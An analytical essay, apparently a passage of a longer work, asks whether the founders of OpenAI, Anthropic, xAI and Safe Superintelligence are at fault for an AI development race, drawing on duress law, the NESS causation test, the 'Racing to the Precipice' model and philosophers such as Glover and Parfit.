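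Anthropic admits in the essay that this creates "a difficult trade-off", because safety-minded research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It said that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, and that the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed by the time it deployed Claude. This is some evidence that Anthropic took the danger of acceleration seriously. But the essay is Anthropic's public defence of itself, so it is weaker evidence of what the founders thought in 2021 than private messages from that year would be.

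The online commenter kouteiheika quotes a blunter version of this reasoning, apparently from an Anthropic document. It describes the company's position as "a calculated bet" that powerful AI is coming regardless and that safety-focused labs should be at the frontier when it arrives. This is close to Altman's 2015 argument, except that his concern was Google rather than other developers in general.

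Musk founded xAI in 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that a year later he was raising billions of dollars for it while putting the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 per cent. At the trial he said he had not made xAI a charity because for-profit companies can be socially beneficial too. In July 2026 he told The Economist that "all roads lead to acceleration", so one could be sad about it "or join the club", according to MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount*. That is a reason to take part in a race, but it doesn't show that taking part makes anyone safer. Musk may have had better reasons for founding xAI, and a remark made three years later is poor evidence of what they were.

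In 2024, Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The company said it would build only one product, a safe superintelligence, and would shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. Its founders tried to reduce in advance the pressure that other labs cite as an excuse. They could still intensify the race by hiring scarce researchers or giving competitors a reason to hurry.

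### The case for entering

The strongest defence of founding a new lab starts with researchers' need for access to frontier models. If the worst problems appear only in these models, researchers who refuse to build them must rely on companies that do, and those companies can limit what outsiders see or publish. A safety-minded lab can run its own experiments and apply the results directly to its products. Its rivals may also copy methods that work, and it can hire people who would otherwise have built the same systems under less careful managers.

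A lab at the frontier can also influence policy. Brockman wrote in 2018 that governments reportedly mistrusted advice from companies, and that he hoped OpenAI could give them advice they would trust. That April, OpenAI's draft charter claimed that safety and policy advocacy would be "insufficient" without work at the cutting edge. The founders also started OpenAI because they feared that one company would control the technology and might misuse it, even if that company was careful.

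Critics can accept that researchers need access to frontier models but deny that they need to start a company to get it. Anthropic's founders could have stayed at OpenAI or negotiated access to another lab's systems. But if they left because they no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders, staying would have meant depending on those leaders for access. Another lab could also withdraw the access it gave to outside researchers.

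To justify entering the race on safety grounds, founders need to believe that their lab's greater care would reduce the risk by more than the added competition would increase it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Lab A has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it leads, while the more careful Lab B would have a 6 per cent chance. If Lab B has a one in four chance of taking the lead, its entry lowers the risk by a quarter of the four-point difference, or one percentage point. But if the extra competition makes every lab hurry and adds two points, Lab B's entry raises the overall risk by one point, even though it is the more careful lab.

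More generally, entry lowers the risk only if

q × (a − b) + m > s

Here q is Lab B's chance of taking the lead, and a and b are the risks if Lab A or Lab B leads, respectively. m is how much Lab B's research and influence on others reduce the risk, and s is the risk that a faster race adds. Founders talk most about the difference between a and b, but the defence depends just as much on q and s.

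Musk's emails contain rough estimates of q. In December 2015 he told OpenAI's first staff that Google and others far outmatched them but that he liked the odds. In February 2018 he thought that even if OpenAI joined Tesla, the chance of becoming "a counterweight to Google is small". That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google at zero unless it changed dramatically. He turned out to be wrong, but a founder who believed this would have had to justify carrying on almost entirely by m. The low estimates came more than two years after the launch, so they count more against expanding the lab than against founding it.

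### The hostage comparison

In Robinson's example, a man goes to help a relative held hostage, and the captors force him to commit a robbery. He may have known they might do this, but he should still keep his defence of duress, because the chance of saving his relative justified the risk.

Founders who entered AI to make it safer can say the same. They knew that competition might push them to do things they would rather not do, and they accepted this for the sake of people already in danger. But a justified entry does not by itself excuse what they do later. The rescuer still has to prove that the threat was grave enough to excuse the robbery, and Lab B would still have to establish its excuse for skipping the safety test.

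The founders differ from the rescuer in several ways, most of which count against them. The rescuer mainly risks his own life, at least at first, while a lab puts the public at risk without its consent. His arrival doesn't usually make the captors more dangerous, but a new competitor may make Lab A hurry. He also isn't hoping to get rich, as a founder may be, although Altman told Musk in 2022 that he had no equity in OpenAI.

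The rescuer should also call the police first if there is time and they are likely to help. Altman promised in his first email to support all regulation, but a month later he wanted to publish his letter only after the lab had started. He may have judged correctly that governments would do little about AI in 2015, but he would still need to explain why he hadn't tried, just as a rescuer would if he put off calling the police.

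A rescue also needs some prospect of success. Someone who runs into the building with no plan and gives the captors a second hostage has made things worse, even if he acts out of love for his relative. OpenAI had a plan of sorts, with a nonprofit structure and a board that would control dangerous releases. It is harder to say whether the plan was good enough, because the founders were reconsidering the structure within two years.

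### A plea that rests on an earlier plea

In his 2015 email, Altman defended starting a lab with the same argument that labs now use to defend racing, which is that others will build advanced AI anyway, so it is better not to let them build it first. A critic can object that this reasoning is circular, because each new lab helps make the next founder's premise true. Anthropic's founders could cite OpenAI, Musk could cite OpenAI and Google when he founded xAI, and Sutskever could cite all of them. If five groups each concluded that the world needed one more careful lab and founded one, there would be five labs racing.

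The founders' comparisons with one another also conflict. OpenAI's founders thought themselves safer than Google, Anthropic's founders set out to give safety more weight than other developers did, and Musk trusts himself more than Altman. They can't all have founded the most careful lab, which is a reason to doubt their claims. It doesn't refute them, because a later founder may still have been right that their lab would be more careful than the leading lab at the time.

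The founders have a good reply to the main objection. A response to danger is not suspect merely because the danger came from people responding to an earlier one. If one driver swerves to avoid a child and a second swerves to avoid the first, both may be justified. The chain also ends at DeepMind, which had no earlier lab to blame. OpenAI's founders had not created DeepMind, so the danger they cited in 2015 was other people's doing.

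That reply is weaker for founders who had helped build the rival they later cited. Musk co-founded and funded OpenAI years before he started its rival xAI. Anthropic wrote in *Core views* that several of its founders had worked out how models improve as they grow, and that the team had led the training of GPT-3, which it called arguably the first modern large language model. Musk and Anthropic's founders therefore cite a danger they helped create, and the question becomes whether they were at fault in their earlier work at OpenAI.

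These founders could answer that they were trying to correct a mistake. Hefendehl would let the reckless sailor keep his excuse if he takes the life jacket for his daughter, partly because repairing one's own mistake is a pressing motive. It would be perverse to let strangers found a safer lab but not the people who best understood what had gone wrong. But this answer works only if the new lab repairs the mistake. According to The News International, Musk said in July 2026 that backing OpenAI had sped up the race in ways he never anticipated. If he had already seen this by 2023, founding another frontier lab was a strange way to repair the mistake.

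### Good intentions and self-assessment

If the founders were sincere, they can answer the charge that they wanted a race. But sincere expectations can still be unreasonable, so the founders may still have been reckless or negligent.

In January 2016, within a month of OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court file warned Musk, one of the founders, that publishing AI research openly might "increase the risk to the world". Sutskever, another founder, replied that the lab would become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, and that openness helped with recruitment in the meantime. His reply shows that he had thought about the risk and that competition for staff was already one of the reasons for taking it.

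Two years later Andrej Karpathy, a member of the founding team who had moved to Tesla, told Musk that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google. He wrote that if it kept publishing its research, "you might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy every advance. He also warned that investors might push a for-profit version in the wrong direction. These warnings don't prove that founding OpenAI was unreasonable, because they came later and concerned how it operated. But if Karpathy was right, the original plan for an open nonprofit had a flaw that someone could have found by asking who would benefit most from free research.

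In *Anthropic*, his notes on *Core views*, Matuschak complains that the essay doesn't discuss the incentives of the company's founders, funders and staff, all of whom will face strong pressure to accelerate. He also asks why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. He is right to raise both points, because they concern s and m, the two quantities on which the defence depends. Anthropic did at least state the danger of acceleration and promise limits on its own conduct, including outside evaluation of its models. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic's leaders also gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier, and later released models that did. If that is true, people who relied on the impression underestimated s.

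The argument for entry also depends on a judgment that the new lab will be more careful than the old one, and the founders made that judgment about their own labs. Musk said during the week of the trial that if "we" build the robots, "I can make sure that they're safe", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. Most people who want to run a dangerous project probably believe they can make it safe.

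In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they shared his fear that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is AI as capable as people at most valuable work). They argued that, for the same reason, it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They also admitted that they had been careless, because they had not seriously considered what would happen if the lab succeeded.

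*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified at the trial that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* reports that two former board members spoke of concerns about his truthfulness. If Murati is right, the episode resembles Lab B's skipped test. It illustrates why a founder's confidence in himself is not enough, though it is little evidence of what Altman's co-founders could have known in 2015.

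The founders can reply that nobody else was available to judge. No regulator licensed AI labs in 2015, and anyone who starts a hospital or a newspaper also has to trust his own motives. A careful founder can give other people the power to stop him, and OpenAI's founders tried this with a nonprofit board. The board removed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. This suggests the safeguard was weaker than it looked, but the attempt still counts in the founders' favour.

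### What evidence would decide it

The most useful evidence would be notes, written before each lab was founded, on how rivals were likely to react. *OpenAI Email Archives* contains no estimate of how much a new lab would speed up Google, although the founders discussed salaries, publicity and board seats in detail. This suggests they may not have considered the question, but both sides selected the messages for other purposes, so an estimate may exist elsewhere.

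Whether entering was justified also depends partly on which alternatives the founders rejected and why. They could have funded independent safety research, joined DeepMind to change it from inside, or campaigned for regulation before building anything. A founder who considered these and had reasons to think they would fail has a much stronger justification than one who only wanted a lab. The terms of their funding also matter, because if investors could demand faster releases, the later pressure was easier to predict.

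Google's internal records could show whether it changed its plans when OpenAI appeared. They would not settle what OpenAI's founders knew, and a forecast can be reasonable even if it turns out wrong. But if Google's managers reacted as anyone in the industry would have expected, it would be harder to call the founders' optimism reasonable.

On the public evidence, OpenAI's founders have a fair defence against the charge of recklessness in 2015. They faced one dominant company, set up a nonprofit and planned some controls, though they seem to have given little thought to the race they might start. Anthropic's founders gave a fuller account of why their lab was needed and what it might make worse, but they knew more about how quickly models were improving, so they had to meet a higher standard. Musk's defence of xAI is the weakest, because he had already tried to make AI safer by founding a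 rival lab and has offered little reason to expect a better result the second time.

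## Was an AI race foreseeable when the labs were founded?

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, researchers had already argued in print that labs racing to build advanced AI would be tempted to cut back on safety. DeepMind's founders started the company in 2010, three years before researchers in Oxford modelled such a race. The founders of Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence had many more warnings to draw on, and some had signed one of those warnings.

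A founder is reckless only if he knew of the risk he was taking, but under the English rule in Hasan it is enough that he ought to have known. The two tests can lead to different results for the same founder, so it matters when each warning appeared and who had read it.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model works like this:

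1. Each team has a level of capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ. A larger μ means that skill counts for more and risk-taking for less.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
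5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is the teams' "enmity". If it is 0, they don't care who wins, and if it is 1, they think a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

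Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But if it wins, it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

s = μ/(en)

If this comes to 1 or more, they take full precautions.

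With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, s falls to 1/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. The table adds the cases where teams know more, calculated with the formulas in the report and μ still at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
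|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model presented in "Racing to the Precipice", having more teams and more enmity between them can make an AI disaster more likely. More information about the teams' capabilities also raises the risk, which the paper describes as surprising. A team has a reason to take risks if it knows it is weak, and knowing that a rival is close behind gives the leading team a reason to hurry.

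Adding teams can lower the risk. If skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and they are less likely to win against many rivals. When μ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

The result about information may not hold in other models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms decide how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. But the mechanism that matters for the race excuse is competitive underinvestment in safety, which the same paper treats as familiar.

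Founders could fairly object that the model has no place for the kind of lab they hoped to build, one more careful than the others, because all its teams have the same enmity and the same dread of disaster. But the emails of OpenAI's founders weaken this objection. They show that the founders distrusted Google and that some of them feared an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's co-founder. People who think a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster have an enmity close to 1, the most dangerous value in the model.

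### The warnings from 2014 to 2023

Nick Bostrom, one of the three Oxford researchers, returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, he added that competing teams could not share what they learned about controlling AI. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter, records his advice to start collaborating early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most. He saw that early collaboration would be hard because few people yet thought the project important. The notes include a doubt from the researcher Miles Brundage, who thought many of Bostrom's proposals depended on AI being easy to improve.

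Six days after OpenAI's launch, Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) criticised the lab's plan to publish its work. Alexander imagined a race between Dr Good, who tests his AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr Amoral wins any fair race because testing takes time. Dr Good can win only if he has a large lead, and he loses that lead if he puts his discoveries on the internet. People in the field had also given Alexander the impression that the competition was already "heating up".

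Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) makes a more careful version of the same argument. Suppose a team needs six more months to make a finished AI controllable. If its rivals are close behind, it can't take the six months without giving up the lead, perhaps to someone less careful. It has the same problem if the safe version of its AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Having more competitors makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. Bostrom thanked DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, among others, for comments and discussion.

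By 2017 people in the industry were signing the warning as a statement of principle. Under the fifth of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The signatories included Musk, Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, according to *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* on Kris Yotam's wiki. That summer, Conn's *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (2017) quoted Musk: "If your competitor is racing toward AI and you don't, they will crush you." His statement, which is close to the race excuse itself, came six years before he founded xAI.

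*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that even talking about AI as a race could encourage people to cut corners. It noted that industry groups were already competing for a limited pool of researchers. The paper won a prize that year sponsored by the Partnership on AI, an association of the leading AI firms (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Best Paper Award*).

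In its Charter the same year, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised to stop competing in some circumstances.

Two years later, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) listed "unsafe development races" among the social conditions that make an AI catastrophe more likely. It added that teams might divert resources from safety even if they all understood the dangers, so a founder could not assume that well-informed rivals would act safely. A 2020 survey, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries and found that the leaders of several dismissed safety concerns.

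In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The letter described the race as already under way rather than as a forecast, with labs "locked in an out-of-control race". Musk signed it, and by July he was promoting xAI, according to Fortune (2023).

### Rivalry, pressure or catastrophe?

Asking whether the founders should have foreseen a race could mean asking whether they should have foreseen rivalry, pressure to cut back on safety, or catastrophe. Lab B's founders certainly foresaw rivalry, since they founded the lab because Lab A existed. But every new company expects competitors, so foreseeing rivalry alone is not enough to establish prior fault.

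Lab B's excuse is that pressure made it skip a safety test. Its founders could have expected that pressure without expecting anyone to die, so requiring that they could have foreseen a catastrophe is too strict. Whether they could have foreseen deaths affects how serious their fault was, and it matters more if a critic wants to blame them separately for founding the lab.

Pressure to cut safety is the nearest equivalent of the compulsion that a gang member ought to foresee, and Armstrong and colleagues described it in 2013. Skipping a safety test is the sort of corner-cutting they warned about, so their warning is specific enough to satisfy even the Court of Appeal's rule in Hasan's case, which required a defendant to have foreseen pressure to commit the type of offence charged.

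The Model Penal Code is more demanding in another way, because a person loses the excuse of duress only if duress was "probable". The 2013 model showed how teams would behave if its assumptions were true, but included no estimate of how likely those assumptions were. A reader in 2015 could have concluded that dangerous pressure was possible but unlikely.

### The tests applied to each founding

The table covers what each lab's founders knew, or should have known, about pressure to cut safety. A "yes" under knowledge is not enough to establish recklessness, because the risk must also be unjustifiable.

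| Lab | Warnings by the time it began | Did the founders know? (recklessness) | Ought they to have known? (English test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | General warnings about dangerous AI | No sign that they expected a race | Probably not |
| OpenAI, 2015 | The 2013 model and *Superintelligence* | Probably, in outline | Yes, but not how intense the pressure would become |
| Anthropic, 2021 | Those, and the warnings of 2015 to 2020 | Almost certainly | Yes |
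| xAI, 2023 | Those, and the pause letter in the same year | Yes, in Musk's case | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | All of these | Yes, in Sutskever's case | Yes |

DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI, and Legg has led its AGI safety work since then, according to TIME. Researchers had published papers on the dangers of AI by 2008, so the founders could have known about the risk of catastrophe. But DeepMind had no comparable lab to race against when it started. What its founders knew in 2016 is relevant to judging what DeepMind did afterwards, but not their decision to start it.

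OpenAI is the difficult case. Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that Musk, Altman and the investor Peter Thiel were involved in the project along with other people "who have read Bostrom". He was an outsider, but he was writing the week after the launch and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. If the founders had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, they knew the general argument about racing, but they may not have applied it to themselves. Their published emails contain no estimate of how Google would react.

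The founders also had less guidance about publishing their research than it now seems. In 2016 Bostrom knew of no earlier academic work on whether openness in AI development was desirable. But Alexander had worked out the main objection to openness within six days. The founders had months to think about it and knew more about their own plans than he did, which is strong evidence that they should have seen the problem, even if they didn't.

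The evidence about Anthropic is simpler, because its founders came from OpenAI. Jack Clark, one of them, testified to Congress on 18 April 2018, nine days after OpenAI published its Charter. He introduced himself as OpenAI's strategy and communications director (Clark, 2018), so he could hardly have missed the Charter's sentence about a competitive race. Sutskever had signed the Asilomar Principles, and his new company promised to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure, so he must have thought about that pressure.

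### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency called hindsight bias. Anyone judging OpenAI's founders in 2026 knows that several labs are racing and that their leaders complain about it, which makes the warnings of 2013 and 2014 look more obvious than they did at the time.

The best protection against hindsight is to ignore evidence from after each founding. Brundage, for example, has since warned that rapid AGI development "is driving corner-cutting", according to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simulated race were more inclined to choose unsafe development when behind. Both support the theory that competition leads to carelessness, but neither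 was available in 2015.

Using only old documents doesn't fully remove hindsight bias, because a critic looking for warnings will find the ones that came true and pass over the rest. A better sign of whether a race was foreseeable is how seriously the people concerned took the warning when it was new. By 2017 the heads of rival labs were signing a principle against cutting corners. In 2015, when OpenAI was founded, the warning about racing was mostly in one technical report and part of a long book, so the hindsight objection is much stronger for OpenAI than for the later labs.

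### Failed predictions and doubts about large models

Founders could also say that predictions about AI had a poor record. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about the first "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, and fifty years later nobody had built one. Experts still disagreed in 2023, when BCS, the British institute for IT professionals, organised a letter rejecting the "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords", as Fortune reported. After decades of mistaken warnings, a founder might reasonably have discounted new ones.

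The warning about racing concerned what would happen if several teams got close to building powerful AI, and it didn't depend on when they did. The founders of an AGI lab can't easily claim they thought AGI too unlikely to worry about. Altman himself had thought that AI development almost certainly couldn't be stopped. If founders thought success unlikely, they should have discounted the benefits of their lab as heavily as its dangers.

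Doubts about large models are a better defence for OpenAI. In 2015 it was unclear what kind of AI would work or how much it would cost. A year later, Bostrom was still unsure whether ideas or computing power would hold developers back. If ideas were the bottleneck, a small nonprofit with good researchers might have kept up without taking on large obligations to funders. The founders could foresee competition for staff, but they could less easily foresee that they would need vast sums for computers and have to answer to the people who supplied the money.

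Anthropic's founders can't argue that the race was unforeseeable, because several of them had worked out how models improve as they grow. By 2021 they had good reason to expect that a frontier lab would need more and more money, and that investors would want something in return.

### Founders who had read the warnings

Another objection is that the founders knew about the danger but were trying to prevent it. To reduce enmity between teams, Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, agreeing on common aims and "sharing technologies or discoveries". OpenAI has a good claim to have followed this advice, since it was founded as a nonprofit that promised to publish its research for everyone's benefit.

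Experts still disagreed about OpenAI's openness policy after its launch. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) described a split within the AI safety community, with many people justifiably afraid of letting a few control AGI. Sutskever expected OpenAI to become less open over time. In a message that Willison (2024) quotes, he wrote that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI.

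But the same researchers also recommended having fewer teams, and thought that encouraging groups to merge was the most useful way to achieve this, whereas OpenAI's founders added a team. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay that appeared after Bostrom's paper on openness, makes this complaint directly, arguing that however dangerous DeepMind was on its own, a credible competitor made it more dangerous.

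The founders' attempt to deal with a danger shows that they knew about it, but it can also help them deny that they disregarded it. A driver who knows the road is icy and fits snow chains isn't reckless just because the chains break, though he may be negligent if he bought bad ones. He is reckless if he knew the chains didn't fit his wheels.

In an article on the governance of AI companies, Fan and Nguyen trace the unusual corporate structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to worries about safety. Whether those structures were good enough depends on what the founders expected them to resist. A board that can block a dangerous release protects the public if its members are willing to let a competitor get ahead. If the founders expected the board to give way whenever a competitor might get ahead, they knew the protection would fail in the situation the warnings described.

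## Does it matter that the race might have happened anyway?

AI labs often say that their rivals would have raced without them, so it is unfair to blame any one founder for the race. If the facts support it, this is a good answer to the charge that a founder started the race. It doesn't excuse a founder for entering a race whose pressures he could foresee, because he would have avoided those pressures by staying out. His entry may also have made the race faster or more dangerous, even if it would have happened without him.

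A race is overdetermined when it would have happened even if any one entrant had stayed out. Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are racing, and any two of them are enough for a race. Each can truthfully say that the race would go on without it. But if this excuses all three, then nobody is responsible for the race, even though all three are running it.

### Two fires and one house

Under the traditional legal "but-for" test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. *The Structure Model Interpretation of Wright's NESS Test* (2003) notes that the test fits common intuitions about causation but gives odd results when a harm is overdetermined.

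Suppose two campers carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. The house would have burned down even if only one of them had started a fire, so under the but-for test neither of them caused the loss.

The law professor Richard Wright proposed a different test in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J. L. Mackie, as *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts. He defined a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. For the first camper's fire, the test works like this:

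1. List conditions that really existed and were together enough to burn the house, such as the first fire, dry grass and a wind blowing towards the house. Leave the second fire off the list.
2. Cross out the first fire.
3. Dry grass and wind don't burn a house by themselves, so the first fire was necessary to that set and counts as a cause.

The same steps show that the second fire was a cause. A third camper's singing nearby was not a cause, because the other conditions are enough without it.

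*Causation and the Law* (Fumerton and Kress 2001) reported that most scholars thought Wright's analysis an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. Under Wright's test, OpenAI is a cause of the present race because Google and OpenAI together are enough for a race and Google alone is not. Anthropic is a cause for the same reason. It did not cause any race that was already under way in 2021, just as a fire that reaches a house after it has burned down doesn't destroy it. But a race can stop, whereas the destruction of a house is permanent, and Anthropic may be one of the causes of the race continuing.

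Founders sometimes use "anyway" in another sense, to mean that another group would have founded a similar lab in their place. This argument is weaker under Wright's test than under the but-for test, because Wright's test counts only conditions that existed. The camper's fire still caused the house to burn, even if an arsonist was waiting with matches in case it went out.

In a race with ten labs, even the weakest counts as a cause, because it and any one of the others could make a race. Wright (2021) later separated causation from legal responsibility and liability in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*. A founder cannot escape blame just because others did the same thing, but critics need more than causation to show how much blame he deserves.

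### The weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined an excuse similar to the race excuse in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example, in the Polish translation (Glover 2003, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*), is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same. Few people would accept this excuse from a killer, but Glover thinks anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

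Glover's most promising answer appeals to side effects. If the scientist turns the job down, he can do useful research that the next applicant might not have done. His refusal may make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits that these reasons don't always apply, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospect of work may be right to take the job.

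Founders of AI labs rarely resemble that scientist. They usually have other good options, and people in the field notice what they do. When researchers known for their warnings about AI start a company to build it, others may find it easier to do the same.

Glover also describes spirals, in which the number of people doing something influences how many others do it. When people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls and still fewer people buy it. A new AI lab could have a similar effect if it persuades investors and rivals that they need to hurry. The lab might then add a good deal to an existing race.

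### Two killers

In Glover's example the other applicants have not yet acted, but Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described a case in which both people act. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Given that Y shoots, X's shot leaves the man no worse off, and the same is true of Y's shot given that X shoots. If we judge each act only by its own effects, we have to say that neither killer did anything wrong.

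Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He defined the group responsible as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. This excludes bystanders, but there is no single smallest group among the three labs, because any two of them could have prevented the race by staying out. Parfit noticed this problem in a case where five people stand on a platform to raise trapped miners and four would have been enough, and he said that his definition needed a further claim to deal with it.

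Parfit later abandoned the appeal to what people do together. In his rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he argued that only individuals can be blamed, and that their blame depends on what they had reason to believe. If the two killers fire independently, each expecting to kill, both are guilty of attempted murder and it would be fair to punish both as murderers. If they agree beforehand that both will shoot, each does wrong by agreeing, because the death is not yet overdetermined at that point and each makes it more likely that the other will fire.

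The later view suits the problem of prior fault better. Even if historians prove that the race would have happened without OpenAI, that does not by itself clear its founders, who need to have had good reason to believe it in 2015. A race that no single lab can stop today may also have become unstoppable through choices people made when it was still avoidable.

The draft also distinguishes cases where one person's restraint changes nothing from cases where it makes things worse. Parfit thinks a person ought to hold back if doing so is harmless and there is any chance that enough others will join in. If holding back alone would do damage, the person has to predict what the others will do. Labs usually claim that stopping would make things worse because a less careful rival would take the lead. A lab cannot establish this merely by showing that the race would go on.

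In his book *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people can be accountable for a harm even if their own actions made no difference to it. About 8,000 airmen took part in the bombing of Dresden in 1945, and none of them individually affected the result. Kutz holds them all accountable because each intentionally took part in what they did together.

*Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013) defends the opposite view, that when we hold someone to account for an event, we assume that her actions and intentions help to explain why it occurred. Even if Kutz is right, his principle fits rival labs badly, because the airmen were carrying out a common plan, whereas Lab B is trying to beat Lab A. The principle would apply more naturally to people who work for the same lab.

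### A small chance of a large effect

Many people can together cause serious harm even when each appears to contribute nothing. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines thousands of factories whose chimneys scatter poison so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory. The combined pollution still makes people ill, although each owner can say that one molecule hurts nobody. Kagan rejects holding each owner responsible for an equal share of the illness, because that share does not measure what the owner's factory changed. He argues instead that individual acts in such cases do make a difference.

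*Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) summarises his argument for cases with a threshold, such as buying a chicken. Suppose that a shop orders N more chickens each time it has sold N. Most purchases have no effect on the order, but each has a 1/N chance of triggering it. The expected effect is therefore

1/N × N = 1 chicken

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that this reply fails, partly because real shops waste stock and order in advance, so a single customer's chance of changing an order may be far below 1/N.

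That difficulty matters less for AI, where there are only a few leading labs and each may have billions of dollars to spend. A founder who doesn't know whether his entry will make the others hurry should take into account the chance that it will.

### Joining a race that others started

If the Model Penal Code's duress rule applied to the race, a founder who recklessly exposed himself to its pressure would lose the excuse even if he did not bring the race about. The man who drives for armed robbers can truthfully say that they would have been just as violent without him, but he would not have been under their pressure if he had not gone to work for them.

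The race would have gone on without Lab B, so the but-for test clears its founders of starting it. But the same test counts against them on their need to keep a company alive in the race, because they would not have had that need if they had stayed out.

Whether the race would have happened anyway therefore matters to only one form of the race excuse. If Lab B says that skipping a safety test was the lesser evil, its critics can cite prior fault only if the lab helped create the emergency, and Lab B can partly answer them by showing that the race would have happened without it. If Lab B says that the pressure was too strong to resist, it doesn't matter who started the race.

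Founders who were certain that a race was coming have a weaker case on this second plea. If a founder believes, as Altman did in 2015, that nobody can stop the development of AI, he can argue that his own lab will change little, but he can hardly say later that he had no reason to expect competition.

Anthropic's founders have a better reply than most, since they already worked at OpenAI and would have faced the same pressure if they had stayed. But they could have left frontier development altogether. It is much harder for a founder who has taken investors' money and hired a large staff to quit than for an employee who objects to a decision.

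### Six months earlier

Even if nobody could have prevented a race, its speed and danger could still depend on who entered. Glover's essay helps to explain why by contrasting voting with using an electric heater during a power shortage. A vote that doesn't change who wins has no effect on the result, but each heater makes the blackout slightly longer.

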